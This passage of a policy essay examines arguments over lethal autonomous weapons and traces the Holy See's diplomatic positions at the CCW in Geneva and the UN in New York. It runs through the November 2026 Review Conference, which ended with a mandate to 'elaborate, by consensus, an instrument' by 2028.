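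*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) tries to make control measurable. It scores a system on whether the state using it understands it, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit the result. The illustrative weights are 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, respectively. A weapon that nobody can stop after launch could still score 0.70 out of 1 if it got full marks for everything else. Good records shouldn't make up for being unable to stop a weapon, so it would be better to require a minimum score on each test.

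*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) raises a different objection, that it seems paradoxical to buy an autonomous system and then limit its autonomy so that a person can supervise it. The paper would replace "control" with "command" as the standard. Command may describe military practice better, but a commander can direct a mission without considering any of the people it kills. A government could therefore meet that standard and still let a machine decide to kill, which Francis wanted to forbid.

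### One attack, step by step

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to watch a farm track for two hours because she expects fighters with rocket launchers to use it. Four people come along. The software classifies one of them, a man carrying a long drainpipe on his shoulder, as a fighter, and the drone kills him.

The designers had judged, perhaps years earlier, what a fighter usually looks like and how probable a match should be before the software attacks. They are responsible if they tested it carelessly or concealed a defect. The officials who approved the weapon judged that its error rate was acceptable in certain surroundings, and they are responsible if they lacked the evidence for that. The commander judged that armed people on that track would probably be fighters, and she is responsible if she ignored signs that farmers used the track.

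Then the software compared four people and picked one. No human judged that this man was a fighter, or wondered whether the tube might be something else. If everyone had taken reasonable care beforehand, there may be nobody to punish, although under Crootof's proposal the state would still be responsible. A sniper could have made the same mistake and been equally blameless, but he would have judged this man, might have waited for a better view, and could explain afterwards what he had seen.

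Now suppose the tube really was a rocket launcher and the man was a fighter. Responsibility is then easy to assign, because the commander got the attack she intended. The argument from judgment still applies, since nobody considered the man individually, but it looks much more like an objection to long-range war in general.

If he drops the launcher and raises his hands, the objection is strong again. The law forbids attacking someone who is surrendering, and the commander could not have judged a surrender that had not yet happened. Software that reliably recognised surrender would solve the legal problem, but it would not satisfy Francis.

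Adding an operator with a video feed and fifteen seconds to cancel the attack would restore human judgment if she was watching one drone, had a clear picture and felt free to say no. If she was watching twenty, she might let almost every attack proceed. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) notes that time pressure can make oversight "more formal than meaningful". In that case, the army would have someone to blame for the attack, but nobody would have judged whether it should go ahead.

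### A ban or rules?

Of the three arguments, only the one from judgment supports a complete ban on machines selecting people to kill, and only in the version where moral agency belongs to humans by nature. That ban would not cover a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles, because the gun does not select people. The Harpy is a harder case, since it selects radars but may kill their crews.

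A ban based on what a weapon usually does to civilians is easier to challenge. In *Robots as “Evil Means”* (2016), Sparrow gives the example of anti-personnel mines, which an army can lay in marked areas fenced off from civilians. Defenders of autonomous weapons can likewise propose using them where civilians are rare, such as on the open sea. If the objection is only that machines "currently" lack moral discernment, it supports a moratorium until someone shows that machines have acquired it, or tight limits on where armies may send them.

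The argument from responsibility mainly supports regulation that requires a named officer for each launch, limits on area and duration, and records that investigators can examine. It would also justify a ban on systems whose behaviour nobody could understand or predict, which may be what Leo had in mind.

The argument from escalation supports any limits that rivals will jointly accept and can check, and it could extend to machines that kill nobody, such as those that jam an early-warning radar. It gets stronger as the weapons improve, because going without a weapon that works well puts a country at a greater disadvantage. The argument that machines aren't competent enough gets weaker as they improve. Two governments could therefore support the same moratorium, one because the weapons are still unreliable and the other because they will soon be reliable, and then disagree about when to lift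 it.

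## How closely do they follow the Geneva mission, and how have governments responded?

Gallagher's requests of September 2023 seem to have been new to the general debate, but the Holy See had already made them in Geneva. On 15 December 2021 Monsignor John Putzer, then temporarily in charge of the Geneva mission, asked the CCW's Sixth Review Conference for a legally binding instrument, a moratorium in the meantime, and an international organisation for AI. Zengarini (2021), in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, quotes him as saying it was imperative to ensure "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision over weapon systems". Gallagher used almost the same sentence in New York twenty-one months later, with "oversight" in place of "supervision".

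### When each demand appeared

Human control is the oldest demand. In November 2013, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the observer in Geneva, supported a proposal to start CCW talks on LAWS. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (2013), he objected that an automated system relies on its programming and has no innate sense of right and wrong. The following May, he told the first CCW meeting on the subject that "meaningful human intervention" must always be present in decisions over life and death, according to Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014). He also suggested the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent, which states adopted before those weapons had spread.

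By 2016 the mission was arguing for a ban. A collection from the Caritas in Veritate Foundation (2021) lists the mission's working paper from that April, "Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems". Catholic News Agency (2018) reported that Tomasi's successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, asked the CCW for a ban in November 2018. The first call for a moratorium is harder to date, but Zengarini wrote that Putzer was "reiterating" it, so the Holy See must have made it before December 2021.

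| Demand | Earliest known Geneva statement | First known speech by Gallagher or Parolin at the UN in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | May 2014, with the underlying argument in November 2013 | September 2023 |
| Ban or binding treaty | April 2016 | September 2023 |
| Moratorium | December 2021 or earlier | September 2023 |
| International AI organisation | 2021 | September 2023 |

The delay probably doesn't reflect any disagreement. AI was much more prominent in 2023 than in 2014, and the UN Secretary-General had proposed a treaty in July 2023.

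The Geneva mission was again ahead on the moratorium's wording. In a statement to the GGE on 26 August 2024, Balestrero asked for a "solid legally binding instrument" and, "in the meantime", an immediate moratorium on development and use, according to Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban* (2024). Gallagher very likely meant the same when he called for an "immediate" moratorium in 2025, and left out the time limit for brevity.

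The proposal for an AI organisation has had a less steady history. Putzer wanted the organisation to help all states join in "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses". Those words closely follow Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises countries help with civilian nuclear technology as part of a bargain in which they give up nuclear weapons. An AI organisation could make a weapons treaty more attractive to poorer countries in the same way, though there is no sign that Putzer proposed such a bargain. Gallagher dropped the organisation after 2023, but InfoVaticana reported that the Holy See revived it in Geneva in November 2026, and described its task as supervising the development of these systems. That would be a much stronger role than exchanging information, but the description may be the reporter's interpretation.

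Parolin's main point in 2026, that someone must answer for each death, also has a long history in Geneva. In 2013 Tomasi asked who was responsible when a pilot thousands of miles away broke the law. In 2014 he warned that autonomous weapons would create an "accountability vacuum".

### What the diplomats specify in Geneva

Putzer had given each of the three adjectives in Gallagher's sentence a distinct meaning. Supervision is "adequate" if it preserves ethical principles and compliance with international humanitarian law. It is "meaningful" if the human person remains the point of reference even where no specific law applies. It is "consistent" if the weapon can never contradict the purpose that a human authority has set for it. Engineers could test for consistency, since a weapon that added a new type of target during a mission would fail. The Harpy would probably pass because it attacks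 only the type of target its crew intended.

In 2013, Tomasi had asked for a more demanding standard for decisions about remotely piloted drones. The people making these decisions should be trained and well informed, and have enough time to make a sound ethical judgment. An operator with fifteen seconds to cancel an attack would rarely meet that standard.

In August 2021 the Geneva mission warned that swarms of small drones could misidentify targets in cities because they had learned from limited data, Catholic Review (2021) reported. Three years later Balestrero commented on the GGE chair's "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised as the talks went on. He supported analysing weapons by function to identify those wholly or partly incompatible with existing law and then "establish prohibitions and restrictions accordingly". He also welcomed the draft's references to "appropriate control"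 and "human judgement", but wanted states to clarify them.

The Holy See set out this approach most clearly in its working paper for the Seventh Review Conference, held in November 2026. According to InfoVaticana, it proposed a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ban would cover systems that target human beings and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", according to the text quoted by Catholic Culture.

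This answers some questions that the New York speeches left open. A weapon that chose individual soldiers as targets would be illegal, however accurate it was, while a ship's anti-missile gun would be regulated rather than banned. The Harpy is still a difficult case because its users can expect to kill radar crews, which makes it odd to call those deaths accidental.

The second category is also stricter than current law, which allows some expected civilian deaths if they are not excessive compared with the military advantage. Under the Holy See's wording, an autonomous weapon would be illegal if its users expected it to kill even one bystander. InfoVaticana paraphrases the category as weapons that "can" cause accidental victims, which is stricter still and would cover almost any explosive weapon. Negotiators would have to decide how likely casualties must be for the ban to apply, and whether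 to judge the weapon or each use of it.

The paper also explains how the miscalculation that worried Gallagher in 2025 might happen. It says "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could cause rapid escalation. For example, one side's drones might mistake the other's automatic evasive manoeuvre for preparation for an attack, and fire before an officer on either side understood what was happening. The rest of the paper repeats the argument from judgment, that machines "can make only calculations", as quoted in Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026).

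A legal argument has also been prominent in Geneva. Putzer invoked the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law that protects people in war under the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. Balestrero's 2024 remark about a growing "conscience publique" seems to allude to it. If public conscience rejects killing by machine, lawyers could argue that such killing is already unlawful. The legal scholar Diego Mauri takes this possibility seriously in his appraisal of the Holy See's position. But many governments treat the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules, not as a prohibition in itself, and the public conscience is hard to establish.

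### What it means to echo Geneva

Parolin and Gallagher often repeat wording that the mission used first, but this doesn't show that the mission made the policy. Since 2014, Gallagher has run the section that instructs the mission, so he may have approved Putzer's sentence in 2021, or his office may have written it.

In February 2026, for example, Monsignor Daniel Pacho told the Conference on Disarmament that states should establish a moratorium on LAWS immediately, Crux (2026) reported. The Conference is a separate negotiating body in Geneva that has been deadlocked for years. Pacho is the Secretariat's undersecretary for multilateral affairs, according to *Holy See: Outer space and AI must not be weaponized* (2026), so he works under Gallagher rather than on the Geneva mission's staff, and his speech came directly from headquarters.

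The wording has also passed back and forth. After Gallagher and Pope Francis had both used Putzer's sentence in 2023, the New York mission quoted it in a *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies*, at another UN disarmament meeting. Balestrero built much of his August 2024 statement from Francis's G7 speech. The speeches are therefore better seen as one policy, which the diplomats in Geneva explain in more detail. New York speeches can also include points that were not prominent in the Geneva statements on LAWS, such as Gallagher's warning about AI in nuclear command.

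### The 2026 deadline

The New York mission repeats the main demands each October in the First Committee and adds Guterres's target of a treaty by 2026. It welcomed the target on 11 October 2023, two weeks after Gallagher's speech, in its *Statement at the General Debate of the First Committee* (2023), and the Holy See welcomed it again in 2024. *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia* (2025) urged all states to support Guterres's call.

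In 2023 the mission quoted Guterres's recommendation only as far as "human control or oversight", leaving out his condition about humanitarian law and his proposal to regulate other autonomous weapons. The ban it described was therefore broader than his, because it would include a weapon that worked without human control but could be used in compliance with that law.

None of these three statements mentioned a moratorium, although in another statement in 2024 the Holy See asked states to hold back in the meantime. On 24 October 2025 the Holy See (2025) also compared weapons without meaningful human control to landmines, which anyone can set off. A year later, Parolin may therefore have chosen the broad phrase "automated processes" deliberately.

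Guterres renewed his appeal in August 2026 with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026). By then nobody could expect a finished treaty that year, and they asked the November conference to move towards negotiations.

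### How states voted, and what they want

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on LAWS in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a second in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a third by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia opposed all three, while the United States supported the first two and opposed the third.

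These totals overstate the support for a treaty. The first resolution asked Guterres to collect governments' views, and the second arranged consultations in New York. A government could vote for either without accepting any limit on its weapons. Halfway through the Review Conference in Geneva, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

Russia has maintained in the CCW that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons and doesn't need updating. The United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. American diplomats have also argued in the CCW that autonomy can make attacks more precise and spare civilians, much as Arkin does. Washington also has a military interest in autonomy. In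 a January 2026 memo quoted by Crux, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the armed forces "must more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into their planning.

Israel also opposed a timetable for a treaty. Britain did not join the 50 states that called for a negotiating mandate in October 2026, and it has argued that existing law is sufficient. China's position is harder to classify. In a 2022 working paper, it supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them narrowly. The definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop once launched and that kill indiscriminately, among other conditions, and few armies would want such weapons.

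Supporters of a treaty say that autonomy creates problems that the drafters of existing law did not anticipate. A group of 50 states, led by Ireland and including France, Germany and Italy, proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a one-year deadline at the conference, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes The Guardian's reporting.

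### The Review Conference

The GGE adopted its final report on 3 September 2026. In its working paper, the Holy See took the report as a starting point and argued that states should now turn what they had learned into a concrete framework. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls the report "heavily watered-down".

On 30 October Pope Leo asked the states due to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps to ban LAWS, as ABC Color's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas* (2026) reported. He said AI itself had to be "disarmed". According to Silverman, he wanted decisions about the use of force to remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". This is close to Parolin's wording in September, though Leo's English text uses "oversight" where Parolin spoke of control. Vatican texts pass through several languages, so such differences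 are weak evidence of a policy change.

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold gives the most detailed account of what followed. He works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, but an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), supports his description of the outcome.

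Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", which would have changed very little because the GGE had been considering and formulating elements of an instrument since 2023.

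Supporters of a treaty then made concessions through Friday night. They replaced the protocol with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text included a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three both were gone from the text. The objection to the phrase was odd because the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Balestrero had also used the phrase in 2024.

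The conference ended early on Saturday with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. This is a small advance, since diplomats are now supposed to write an instrument and not just a list of possible elements. But the instrument might not be legally binding, and any of the CCW's 128 parties can still block it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The Holy See got neither its moratorium nor a commitment to a binding treaty, and governments missed Guterres's deadline.

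Russia's part in this is clearer than America's. Løvold writes that both governments gradually weakened the text, but the decisive objections he describes from the last night were Russian. Delegates also told each other that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, no moral or legal argument made in the room could have changed the result.

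### Did any government act on the Holy See's words?

There is no good evidence that any delegation cited the Holy See's interventions or changed its position because of them. Løvold doesn't mention the Holy See in his account of the conference. The Associated Press names Pope Leo among those urging quick action, but doesn't connect him to any government's decision. The working paper is dated 19 November, the fourth day of a five-day conference. If delegates first saw it then, it came too late to have much effect on the text, although they had known the Holy See's general position for years.

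Campaigners have paid more attention. Human Rights Watch, which already wanted a ban, welcomed Leo's encyclical. Jonathan Frerichs of Pax Christi, a Catholic peace movement that also already wanted one, said before the 2021 Review Conference that the Holy See had made the case "as well as anybody", according to *Push to ban ‘killer robots’ gets a boost from the Vatican*.

Some governments use arguments similar to the Holy See's. Guterres has reported that many states consider it simply unethical to delegate the decision to kill to a machine, according to the ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026). They could have reached that view without the Holy See. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and regulating others, and this may have influenced the Holy See's 2026 proposal. Most of the seven countries leading the push for a treaty have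 large Catholic populations, but that is weak evidence of the Holy See's influence. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico also led the diplomatic effort for the 2017 nuclear ban, and their record on disarmament explains their position at least as well.
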